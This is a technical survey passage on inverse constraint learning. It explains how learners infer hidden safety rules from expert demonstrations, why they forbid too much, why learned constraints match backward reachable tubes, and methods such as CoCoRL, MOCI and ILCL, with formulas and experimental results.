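A learner can safely break rules while practising in a simulator without a lion, however often it crosses the lower bridge. If there is no simulator and it has to practise on the real bridge, the lion could kill it on the first crossing. Practising in a learned model of the dynamics avoids that danger, but the model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the learner has to try out its shortcuts.

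## How can a learner tell a forbidden action from one nobody happened to take?

Suppose everyone who crosses a park on the way to a café takes the gravel path. Nobody walks through the flower bed, because it is off limits, or along the far fence, because it is out of the way. Both places are empty in recordings of these walks, so they look alike. A learner that bans both has learned an *over-conservative constraint*, one that forbids safe behaviour only because no one demonstrated it.

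This mistake fits the data best because the demonstrations are most likely when everything else is forbidden, as the three-route example showed. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution. No demonstration can contradict it, and a robot that follows it will do well on the demonstrated task but fail when someone asks it to fetch a ball from beside the fence.

### Why a noisy model forbids too much

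The maximum-entropy model gives every permitted route some probability, however bad the route. In the example, where every demonstrator took the detour, forbidding the long way as well as the shortcut added 0.05 nats per demonstration at $\beta=1$, and it would add 0.0025 at $\beta=2$. The gain shrinks as the demonstrator becomes more careful, but it reaches zero only for a perfect optimiser. A perfect optimiser would never take the long way even if it were permitted, so the learner can infer nothing from that route's absence in the demonstrations.

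Kim and colleagues describe the same effect in deep reinforcement learning, where training commonly includes an entropy bonus. An agent trained this way keeps a small chance of visiting every state it can reach. The expert's recordings cover only some of those states, so a learner that compares the agent's behavior with the recordings will find a difference in every state the expert skipped, and it can improve its score by forbidding all of them.

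In principle, more demonstrations would solve the problem, because a demonstrator who behaved like the model would eventually take every permitted route and so prove that it was allowed. But at $\beta=1$, that demonstrator would take a route that scores ten points less than the detour only about once for every 22,000 detours, and real people may never take it.

### The smallest rule that explains the detours

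One remedy is to make the learner pay for each prohibition. Liu and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{C}\;\ln m(C)-\alpha\,|C| ,$$

where $C$ must not forbid any demonstration, $m(C)$ is again the probability that a trajectory under the nominal model breaks $C$, and $|C|$ is the size of the constraint set. In the example with three routes, forbidding the shortcut gives $\ln m=-0.133$, and forbidding the long way as well raises this only to −0.126. Any charge $\alpha$ above 0.007 therefore keeps the long way open. Taken literally, the formula also makes the learner forbid something even when there is no hidden rule, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

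Scobee and Sastry considered penalizing the size of the constraint set but didn't, because the learner would have to compare every combination of constraints. Their nine-by-nine grid has 81 cells, which gives about $2.4\times10^{24}$ possible sets of forbidden cells before counting actions or features. Adding one constraint at a time and stopping at a threshold has a similar effect with much less computation. They also mention choosing from a library of plausible constraints, which an earlier project built by calculating likely unsafe regions from a system's dynamics.

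The preference for small constraints depends on what counts as small. Scobee and Sastry count a single state, a single action and a single feature as one constraint each, so banning a feature that covers half the map counts as no larger than banning a single state. This helps if the learner has a feature for flower beds, because one constraint then covers every flower bed in the park. But if its nearest feature is "grass or flowers", the smallest explanation would also ban the lawn.

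*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* marks demonstrated states as safe and leaves the rest unlabelled at first. The learner trains a policy and keeps only the runs that score clearly higher than a demonstration from the same starting point. Each of these runs presumably broke a rule somewhere, but most of its states may be harmless. The learner therefore measures each state's average distance to the nearest demonstrated states and labels the state unsafe if that distance exceeds a threshold $d_r$. It then trains a classifier on the safe and unsafe examples.

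In the park, a walk along the fence would take longer than the gravel path, so the learner would discard it and leave the fence unlabelled. A walk through the flower bed would stay in the data. The learner also needs a threshold, $d_r$. If it is zero, the learner treats nearly every unvisited state in the remaining runs as unsafe, and if it is too large, real hazards near the demonstrations go unlabelled. Peng and Billard suggest setting it to roughly the distance that demonstrators keep from an obstacle. They admit the choice can be tricky, particularly when the state mixes quantities with different units.

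CF-KKT, the method that generates shortcuts with a learned model of the dynamics, also ignores unvisited places that offer no extra reward. Zhang and colleagues tested whether its learned constraints left enough room to do the task by planning routes through two-dimensional mazes using only the cells each method classified as safe. In the Zigzag maze, CF-KKT's routes reached the goal from an average of 18.7 out of 20 starting points, compared with 17.3 for ICSDICE, and spent 9% of their time steps inside real obstacles, compared with 21% for ICSDICE. In the Wide maze, CF-KKT reached the goal slightly less often (17.7 against 18.3), with violations in 8.5% of steps instead of 20%. The extra safety in these two mazes therefore did not come from blocking access to the goal. Even a planner that used the true obstacles entered them in 6% of steps in Zigzag and 3% in Wide, because the controller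 cut across corners.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues instead use demonstrations of different tasks and assume that all the tasks have the same constraints. One demonstrator can then show that a place is allowed even if the others had no reason to visit it. For example, you would expect a friend not to break your plates whether you had asked them to make toast or wash the dishes. Someone making toast may never go near the sink, but someone washing the dishes will, which shows that the sink is allowed.

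Kim and colleagues first set up the problem for a single task, as a game with two players. The *policy player* tries to earn as much of the known reward as it can. The *constraint player* picks a cost function $c$ from a set of candidates, looking for one that gives the learner a high cost and the expert a low one. With $J(\pi,f)$ again standing for the average total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, the aim is

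$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{c}\; J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\le 0 .$$

The learner must earn at least as much reward as the expert while violating no candidate constraint more than the expert does. This allows the learner to be safer than the expert, whereas imitation learning would require the two to match.

Each round of the game has two parts. Given the current cost function $c_i$, an inner loop of constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy $\pi_i$. It raises the price $\lambda$ on violations until the learner's cost is no higher than the expert's, using the update described earlier. The constraint player then chooses

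$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)-R(c),$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R(c)$ is a regulariser that keeps the choice from jumping about. The sum runs over all the policies so far, so the constraint player doesn't forget a shortcut just because the latest policy has stopped using it.

In the three-route example, the policy player first takes the shortcut. The expert never does, so the constraint player puts a cost on it. In the next round, the inner loop increases the weight on that cost until the policy player switches to the detour and behaves like the expert. A policy player that only maximises reward never tries the long way, so the constraint player has no reason to forbid it. But if an entropy bonus makes the policy player take the long way 5% of the time, the constraint player gains by putting a cost there too.

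### What the game guarantees

Theorem 3.1 in Kim and colleagues' paper concerns the constraint player's *regret*, which measures how much better it could have scored by playing the single best cost function in every round. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average regret per round and $c^*$ the true constraint. Then at least one of the learned cost functions leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

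If episodes last 1,000 steps and the average regret is 0.001, the learner's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1. Standard algorithms bring the regret towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

For the reward half of the proof, the inner loop allows the learner as much cost as the expert incurs, so the expert's policy is always one of the options, and the best option earns at least as much reward. For the safety half, suppose the learner broke the true constraint much more than the expert did. The true constraint is one of the candidates, so the constraint player would have scored well by choosing it in every round. But the inner loop keeps the player's score from ever rising above zero, and low regret means that no fixed choice would have done much better. The learner's average excess cost under the true constraint, over all rounds, must therefore be small.

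Kim and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with noticing that this argument requires the expert to be safe but not optimal. But the guarantee doesn't rule out false prohibitions, because a learner that forbids everything the expert didn't do will end up copying the expert, which satisfies both inequalities.

In the multi-task version, each of $K$ tasks has its own known reward, demonstrations, policy player and penalty weight $\lambda$. One constraint player chooses a single cost function for all the tasks. Before the game starts, the learner discards every candidate cost function that gives any expert a cost above zero. During the game, the constraint player compares all the policies with all the experts together. The learner therefore rejects a false prohibition that fits the toast-making demonstrations if the dishwashing demonstrations violate it.

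### How many tasks would settle the rule?

Kim and colleagues' Lemma 3.2 gives a condition under which the demonstrations completely determine the true constraint. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how much time the policy spends on each state-action pair. If we treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per pair, a limit on total cost is a flat boundary with the safe policies on one side. Just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane, the learner needs as many points as there are state-action pairs to determine the boundary.

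The lemma therefore requires as many distinct, optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be able to earn more reward without the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. The learner can then recover the true cost function, apart from its overall scale. Scobee and Sastry's grid has 81 cells and eight moves, so it would require 648 such experts.

The lemma also requires the experts' occupancy measures to lie in the relative interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, which means that each expert at least occasionally uses every state-action pair that any policy could use. An expert who obeys a hard constraint never uses the forbidden pairs, so the lemma can apply to a limit on average cost but not to a rule like staying off the lion's bridge.

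Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are quite strong, and they call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". A robot doesn't need to know whether a place is forbidden if no task will ever give it a reason to go there. Their Theorem 3.5 therefore assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Under that assumption, after enough tasks, the learner will on average be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward.

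The guarantee in Lemma 3.3 requires a number of tasks proportional to $(2T)^2/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For episodes of 100 steps, 1,000 candidate constraints, $\epsilon=0.05$ and a 5% chance of failure, the bound in the proof is about 85 million tasks. This is a worst-case bound, and the experiments needed far fewer. The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks, so the learner could still be dangerous on a rare task.

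### An ant and a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task game on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, with a hidden limit on either its speed or its position. The learner had 20 expert trajectories. It also knew which part of the state mattered and that the rule was linear, so it had little opportunity to invent false prohibitions. The researchers compared the game with a version of Chou and colleagues' method that learns its constraint only once. These are the averages over three seeds:

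| Hidden rule | Method | Error in the learned limit | Reward compared with expert | True cost compared with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, 10 rounds | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Learned once | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Game, 10 rounds | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Learned once | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

The comparison supports learning in rounds but doesn't test the original method, because Kim and colleagues replaced two parts of it. They used a reinforcement-learning search instead of hit-and-run sampling, which was impractical for tasks of 1,000 steps, and a regression instead of the integer program. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the game no longer found the exact limit, but its policy was still as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

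The maze experiment tests false prohibitions more directly. The ant had to get from one of two starting points on the left to one of ten goals on the right. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as one violation, and the learner couldn't see the count. A neural network trained on demonstrations for one goal learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs didn't work either. Each network had presumably learned to forbid whatever lay off its own route, and combining them kept many of those errors.

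One network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the real walls. After a single round, its policies matched the experts' reward and violations, although the learner had never practised in the real maze. Recovering the walls took more rounds, so, as with the ant and its clones in the previous section, the learner behaved well on the training tasks before it had a correct rule. The researchers measured performance on the ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so the results don't show how the learner would perform on a new task.

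*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task game to learn functions that a controller can use to keep a system within safe states. *ILCL* (2025) compares its own method with the multi-task game on rules about order and timing, in tasks such as wiping a surface and fitting a peg into a shallow hole.

The ten goals gave good coverage because Kim and colleagues had spread them along one side of the maze. Ordinary recordings may all come from similar tasks, in which case adding more of them shows few new places to be permitted. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) therefore lets the learner choose the start and end of the next demonstration, so that the expert's route reduces the learner's uncertainty about the constraint. In the park, the learner could request a walk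 to a bench by the fence.

### Learning without knowing the reward

All these methods use the reward to work out what the demonstrators gave up. Lindner and colleagues consider a learner that doesn't know the reward. It sees drivers with different destinations and preferences, and knows only that they all obey the same limits. The learner can't tell whether a driver gave up reward to avoid a manoeuvre or had no use for it, so it has no evidence to distinguish forbidden behaviour from behaviour that nobody happened to show. Their method, CoCoRL, treats both as unsafe, but it can still allow some behaviour that doesn't exactly match any demonstration.

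CoCoRL describes each policy by its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted totals of features such as speed, position or distance from other cars. It assumes that costs are weighted sums of these features. Suppose Anna averages four minutes of speeding per trip and no tailgating, while Ben averages no speeding and six minutes of tailgating. If both are safe, then someone who tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive like Anna or Ben is safe too. This driver averages two minutes of speeding and three of tailgating, so each of their costs is the average of Anna's and Ben's, and if two costs are below a limit, so is their average.

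In mathematical terms, the set of safe policies is *convex*. The learner takes the demonstrators' feature expectations $\mathbf f(\pi_1),\dots,\mathbf f(\pi_k)$ and allows every policy whose own feature expectations are a weighted average of them:

$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1\Big\}.$$

The weighted averages form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the shape you get by stretching a rubber sheet around the points. Every policy in $\mathcal S$ is safe (Theorem 1), even if the demonstrators were poor at their tasks. The flat faces of the hull become the limits of an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, which existing algorithms can solve for a new reward.

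A driver who never speeds and never tailgates would be outside Anna and Ben's hull, because no mixture of the two gives zero for both. CoCoRL would reject even this driver, since it has no information that speeding is bad, and the hidden rule might have been a minimum speed. More generally, for any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints that would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe (Corollary 1). Without further assumptions, a learner that allowed any policy outside the hull would risk allowing an unsafe one.

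The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the feature expectations exactly. If it estimates them from recordings, Theorem 5 gives the number of recordings it needs. For ten features, three hidden limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping every cost within 0.1 of its limit with 95% confidence would take about 47,000 recordings of each demonstrator.

In the grid experiments where the IRL methods produced unsafe policies, CoCoRL always returned safe ones, and with more demonstrations their reward approached that of the best safe policy. CoCoRL also returned safe policies when the researchers moved the goals or switched off the random slips that had affected a fifth of the moves during learning.

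At the simulated crossroads, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. With fewer, the hull was small and the search often found no policy inside it. In those cases, the researchers used a default controller that stopped in front of the crossroads and earned no reward. Some of CoCoRL's low violation rate therefore comes from cars standing still. But whenever the search found a policy inside the hull, that policy was safe.

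### Can it do anything new?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what experts have done, so it can't meaningfully generalise and might do extremely badly on a new task. One of Lindner and colleagues' own comparisons supports this objection. Its baseline stores every demonstrated policy and picks the one with the highest reward on the new task. In the grids, this baseline did exactly as well as CoCoRL, both on the original tasks and with new goals. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, its highest value is always at a corner of the hull, and each corner is a demonstration.

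CoCoRL did better than the baseline when the environment changed. A remembered policy can become unsafe when its actions have different effects, whereas CoCoRL looks for a new policy with suitable feature totals. CoCoRL also did much better at the crossroads when the learner had seen only left and right turns and had to drive straight on. The hull limits feature totals rather than manoeuvres, so it can allow a route that nobody drove.

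Lindner and colleagues also prove that the method eventually stops being too cautious. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the demonstrators are optimal, that rewards are linear in the features, and that new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators'. The true safe set then has a finite number of corners, and each optimal demonstration reveals one. Let $f_v$ be an upper bound on the number of corners. The chance that CoCoRL does worse than the best safe policy is at most $\delta$ after

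$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta/f_v)}{\ln(1-\delta/f_v)}$$

demonstrations. For ten corners and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1,060. For a hundred corners it is about 15,200, and the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

Theorem 4 covers demonstrators who are only noisily rational, but its bound is impractically large. It replaces the $\delta/f_v$ in the denominator with $e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $\beta=1$, ten features and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the bound is about $10^{44}$ demonstrations. The theorem shows that the caution would disappear in the limit, but it gives no useful estimate of how many demonstrations that would take.

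These theorems address Kim and colleagues' point only for new tasks that resemble earlier ones. Kim and colleagues' own Theorem 3.5 has the same restriction, since it also assumes that future tasks come from the distribution the learner has already seen. The main difference is the reward. If the reward is known and the experts are good at their tasks, a learner can tell which actions they gave up reward by not taking, and can leave the rest open. If the reward is wrong, the learner may conclude that experts gave up reward when they didn't, or miss cases where they did. CoCoRL avoids this problem but rejects more safe behaviour.

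### Demonstrators who want different things

People in the same recordings may have different aims, and nobody may have noted who wanted what. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, introduces a method called MOCI that tries to learn the aims and the shared constraints together. It assumes that there are $K$ types of demonstrator, each with its own weights $w_k$ on a common list of features. If a fraction $q_k$ of the demonstrations come from type $k$, a permitted trajectory has probability

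$$P(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)} ,$$

where $R_k$ is the reward under the weights $w_k$, and $Z(C,w_k)$ adds up $e^{R_k}$ over everything the shared constraint set $C$ permits.

The learner starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type of demonstrator and adjusting each type's weights to fit the trajectories it probably produced. It then adds prohibitions one at a time until it reaches a stopping threshold, as Scobee and Sastry do. The evidence for a prohibition can be stronger when demonstrators have different aims. A hiker who likes grass may avoid a rocky slope only as a matter of taste, but taste is a poor explanation if a hiker who loves rocks avoids it too.

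The researchers tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Some demonstrators preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and all were forbidden to enter water. From ten unlabelled trajectories of each type on a six-by-six grid, MOCI recovered both preferences and the ban on water. It also forbade several harmless tiles that neither type had visited. The learned weights for water were negative for both types, so MOCI represented the avoidance of water as both a dislike and a prohibition. The demonstrations could not distinguish between the two because no demonstrator entered the water.

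On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraint was 0.027. McPherson and colleagues' method scored 0.25, and the neural-network method from the 2021 paper *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* scored 0.36. It would be natural to credit the improvement to separating the two types of demonstrator, but another test in the same paper suggests otherwise. The researchers ran MOCI on mixed demonstrations with room for only one set of preferences, and then with room for two, using 50 sets of demonstrations:

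| | One set of preferences | Two sets of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the constraint | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Learned prohibitions that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Real prohibitions that the learner found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

All three differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The version with one set of preferences treats everyone as the same kind of hiker, yet it finds the constraints almost as well. Most of the advantage over the older methods probably comes from fitting the reward to the demonstrations instead of taking it as given. Separating the types did help predict the trajectories, and it might matter more where preferences conflict more sharply than they do on these grids. But in both versions about one inferred prohibition in seven was false, and adding a second set of preferences to the model doesn't add demonstrations on tiles that neither type had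 a reason to visit.

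## Is the learned constraint the rule the demonstrator followed?

Suppose demonstrators follow the rule "don't hit a tree" and show a learner every safe way to drive through a forest, from every direction and at every safe speed. Qadri and colleagues show that the learner will still infer a different rule, whose constraint covers the trees and also every situation in which the demonstrators' car could no longer avoid one.

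### The tree and the stopping distance

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here those where the car is touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set plus every state from which the system can no longer avoid it. The failure set depends only on where the trees are, but the tube also depends on the car.

Take a narrow track with a fallen tree across it, so that the driver can only brake. A car that brakes at $a$ metres per second squared needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Any state closer to the tree than that is in the tube:

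| Speed | Stopping distance, good brakes (5 m/s²) | Stopping distance, weak brakes (2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

A careful driver with good brakes is never 30 metres from the tree at 20 m/s, so the recordings contain neither that state nor a collision with the tree.

Lemma 4.1 in the paper by Qadri and colleagues makes this precise. It compares an expert who avoids only the failure set $\mathcal F$ with one who avoids the whole tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$, when both maximise the same objective $P$:

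$$\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ \mathcal F}P(\pi)\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)}P(\pi).$$

A policy that avoids the failure set can never enter the tube, because failure would then be unavoidable. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, which is part of the tube. Both constraints therefore permit the same policies and have the same best policy for any objective. Demonstrations of more tasks, which helped the learner get rid of false prohibitions, can't show whether the demonstrator's rule was to avoid the tree or to keep the stopping distance from it.

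The argument holds only if the recordings last long enough for the failure to happen. If they end at a finishing line 30 metres before the tree, a driver can cross the line at 20 m/s because the recording stops before any crash. The expert must also plan for the worst case. When wind can push the car, the tube includes states from which only the worst possible gust would cause a crash, and a less cautious driver might pass through one of these states without crashing.

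### Why the learner ends up with the whole tube

The lemma shows that the failure set and the tube explain the demonstrations equally well. The same is true of any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube. Theorem 4.2 explains why a common kind of ICL picks the largest of these sets, which is the tube itself.

The theorem assumes that the expert and the learner both maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. The learner starts with no constraint, so its first policy visits every state it can reach, including those in the tube. The expert visits every safe state and never enters the tube. The learner then fits a classifier that tells its own states from the expert's. Apart from a constant, the best possible classifier gives a state $s$ the cost

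$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ measure how often the unconstrained learner and the expert visit it. A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert gets a cost of 0.69. A state that the expert never visits gets an infinite cost, which the theorem treats as a prohibition. After one round, the forbidden set is exactly the tube.

This requires a perfect solver and demonstrations that cover the whole safe region. The expert's entropy bonus provides that coverage. The learner's entropy bonus again leads it to forbid every state the expert skipped, but here those states are all unsafe. With real drivers, the learned set would be the tube plus any safe states they never visited.

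Scobee and Sastry's method finds part of a tube differently, by working backwards from dead ends as one would to calculate a tube on a grid.

### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated car that moves forward at a speed of 0.6 and must get around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. An agile version can raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. A non-agile version has a limit of 0.7 on both. A disturbance like wind can push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis.

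The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the wind can push it, even diagonally. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it faces the obstacle at close range, the wind can push it in before it can turn.

To find the true tubes, the researchers used *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which treats driving as a game between the controls and the wind. For each state, it calculates how close the car would come to the obstacle under the best possible controls and the worst possible wind. The state is in the tube if the car would enter the obstacle. The calculation used a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 cells.

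For each version of the car, they trained experts that were given the obstacle's location and recorded about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task game on these demonstrations. The learned constraint gave each state a score between −1 and 1, and they treated states scoring above 0.6 as forbidden.

Both the true tube and the learned set were larger for the non-agile car. When plotted, each learned set resembles the true tube for its car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited. Adding more starts and goals would have taken a lot of computation, because the game requires training a separate policy for each task.

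The pictures are better evidence for the claim than the classification scores, which compare the learned sets with the obstacle. A learner that recovered the non-agile car's tube perfectly would be marked wrong on every state in the tube but outside the obstacle. The size of the learned set also depends on the cut-off of 0.6, although this was the same for both cars.

The experiment also suggests why earlier researchers could believe they were recovering the failure set. According to Qadri and colleagues, ICL studies commonly use agile systems, and an agile system's tube is barely larger than its failure set.

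### When the car changes

On the track with the fallen tree, a constraint learned from drivers with weak brakes would make a car with good brakes stay 80 metres from the tree at 20 m/s, twice as far as necessary. The opposite mistake is worse, because a truck with weak brakes that uses a constraint learned from cars with good brakes may not brake until it is 40 metres away, and it will then hit the tree at 14 m/s.

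Qadri and colleagues expect the same of their simulated cars. The constraint learned from the agile car is too small for the non-agile car, which would probably enter the obstacle. If the agile car used the non-agile car's constraint, it would take needlessly long routes. They argue this from the shapes of the learned sets and did not measure crashes or path lengths after transferring the constraints.

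Anwar and colleagues used the example of a speed limit that applies to all vehicles to explain why they moved constraints from one robot to another. A speed limit should transfer well because almost any car can stop accelerating at once, so the tube hardly extends below the limit. A ban on collisions transfers less well because stopping takes distance. Yue and colleagues argued that hard constraints transfer safely, assuming that the same state-action pairs are forbidden in both environments. If the learned constraint is a tube, a change in dynamics can break that assumption even when the obstacles stay in the same place.

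As a possible remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint $\hat c_i$ from each, and combining them:

$$\hat c(s)=\min_i\,\hat c_i(s).$$

The combined constraint forbids a state only if every learned constraint does, so its forbidden set is the intersection of the tubes. The intersection includes the tree because every tube does.

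How much this helps depends on which vehicles are available. On the narrow track, the tube for good brakes lies inside the tube for weak brakes, so adding the weaker cars changes nothing. On open ground, it would help to combine a car that brakes well but steers badly with one that steers well but brakes badly, because the intersection excludes any state that either car could escape. But no car can avoid a tree one metre ahead at 20 m/s, so that state stays forbidden even though the car hasn't hit the tree yet.

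Taking the minimum also makes omissions add up. If five learned constraints each miss a different 2% of the tree, their intersection misses 10% of it. False prohibitions survive only where all five constraints share them. Qadri and colleagues leave the idea for future work, so their experiments don't measure how serious the omissions would be.

They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose the learner on the track can use only the car's position. Some drivers will have crept right up to the tree, so the recordings include every position short of it, and only the tree remains forbidden. A new vehicle could use this constraint, but it would have to work out its own stopping distance.

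### When the tube is what you want

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and a machine and changes an action only when that action would be dangerous. If the filter checked only for contact with the tree, it would let a car keep going at 20 m/s until no action could prevent a collision. So the filter has to act before the car enters the tube.

Engineers often build such filters from a *control barrier function* $B$, which is positive in safe states $x$, negative in unsafe ones and zero on the boundary. In every safe state, there must be an available action $u$ with

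$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $\alpha(B)=B$, then $B$ may fall at a rate of at most 2 when it equals 2, at most 0.1 when it equals 0.1, and not at all at the boundary. A machine that starts in the safe set and obeys this condition therefore stays there. No such function can treat everything except the tree as safe, because a fast car close to the tree has no suitable action. The largest set in which the machine can always stay is everything outside the tube.

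In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai use this connection. They start with known dynamics and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. ICL compares where the controller would go with where the experts went, and the resulting constraint labels simulated states as safe or unsafe. A neural network then learns a barrier function from the labels. The next table compares it with a network trained on the true labels:

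| System | ICL labels: collisions | ICL labels: success | True labels: collisions | True labels: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car. For the quadrotor, part of the gap arose because the researchers saved time during training by choosing actions from a coarse grid instead of retraining the barrier function in every round. When they retrained it in every round, collisions fell to 9.3% and success rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

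The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is the same as the obstacle. The learned constraint included the obstacle but also areas far from it, where no expert had been. An earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe was much more cautious. With that method, the point robot never collided but reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs.

The filters also depend on the score at which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.6 for different systems, and a poor choice made the filters noticeably worse. They suggest trying several values on validation data, which requires someone to recognise failures.

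The work above uses either recordings that include the expert's actions or a controller to compare the recordings with. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier function from observed states, without action or safety labels, while the robot learns to imitate the demonstrations.

### Rules that depend on the past

The failure set and the tube are both sets of states, so neither accounts for how the system reached a state, which matters for many rules. Cho, Jang and Park developed *ILCL* (2025) to learn rules about order and timing.

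In one task, an agent moves among coloured regions. It must always avoid red, and it must avoid blue until it has reached green. If the demonstrations show it going to green and then into blue, a hard constraint on positions can't forbid blue, because demonstrators went there, so the learner may enter blue first and break the rule. If no demonstration enters blue, the learner may forbid it even after a visit to green. No constraint on positions can express this rule, since the same spot inside blue is off limits before the visit to green and allowed afterwards.

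ILCL writes rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. With $d$ for the distance to the nearest region of each colour, the true rule is

$$\Box\,(d_{\text{red}}>0.2)\ \wedge\ \big(d_{\text{blue}}>0.25\;\;\mathcal U\;\;d_{\text{green}}<0.08\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathcal U$ means "until".

The method adapts the game between a constraint player and a policy player. The constraint player starts with a population of short formulas. A formula scores zero if any demonstration breaks it. Otherwise, its score is the share of the learner's practice runs that break it, minus a penalty for length. The constraint player swaps parts between the best formulas, changes them at random, and repeats the process. The policy player then learns to maximize reward under the highest-scoring formula.

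To train that policy, ILCL converts the formula into an *automaton*, which keeps track of progress, here whether the agent has reached green yet. Once this record is part of the state, the rule is again a set of forbidden states, those in which the agent is inside blue and has not yet reached green. The history is therefore like any other missing feature, and a learner whose states included the right record could use an ordinary constraint. ILCL's advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to record.

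From 20 demonstrations, it learned

$$\big(\Box\,(d_{\text{red}}>0.205)\wedge d_{\text{blue}}>0.267\big)\;\;\mathcal U\;\;d_{\text{green}}<0.081 .$$

The formula's numbers are close to the true ones, and it nearly always gives the same result. But a person reading the formula can see that it places no limit on red if the agent starts in green, because the condition after "until" already holds. Such a gap would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

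Cho and colleagues also tested rules for visiting three regions in order, wiping a surface with enough pressure, and fitting a peg into a shallow hole while keeping contact. They then used the learned rules to train new policies in unseen environments, such as a workspace 1.5 times as large with different regions. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. The rival methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except one, which did better at wiping but often got stuck at the start. Their failure is unsurprising, since most of them could not express rules about order.

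ILCL's own policies still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the unseen peg tasks. This could mean that the formula was wrong or that the policy didn't follow it. To separate the two, the researchers took an example formula for each task and looked only at runs that fully obeyed it:

| Task | Runs that obeyed the learned formula but broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 1.3% |
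| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% |
| Wipe with enough pressure | 0% |
| Fit the peg | 11.2% |

For the peg, the formula seems to have been much better than the policy. The researchers point out that training used a Lagrange multiplier, which lets a policy commit small violations to gain reward, and that a run counts as a violation if the policy breaks the constraint at even one time step.

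The training holes were tilted by at most 10°. In a further test, a robot arm used the learned peg rule with real holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°. It fitted the peg each time, after four hours of policy training per hole.

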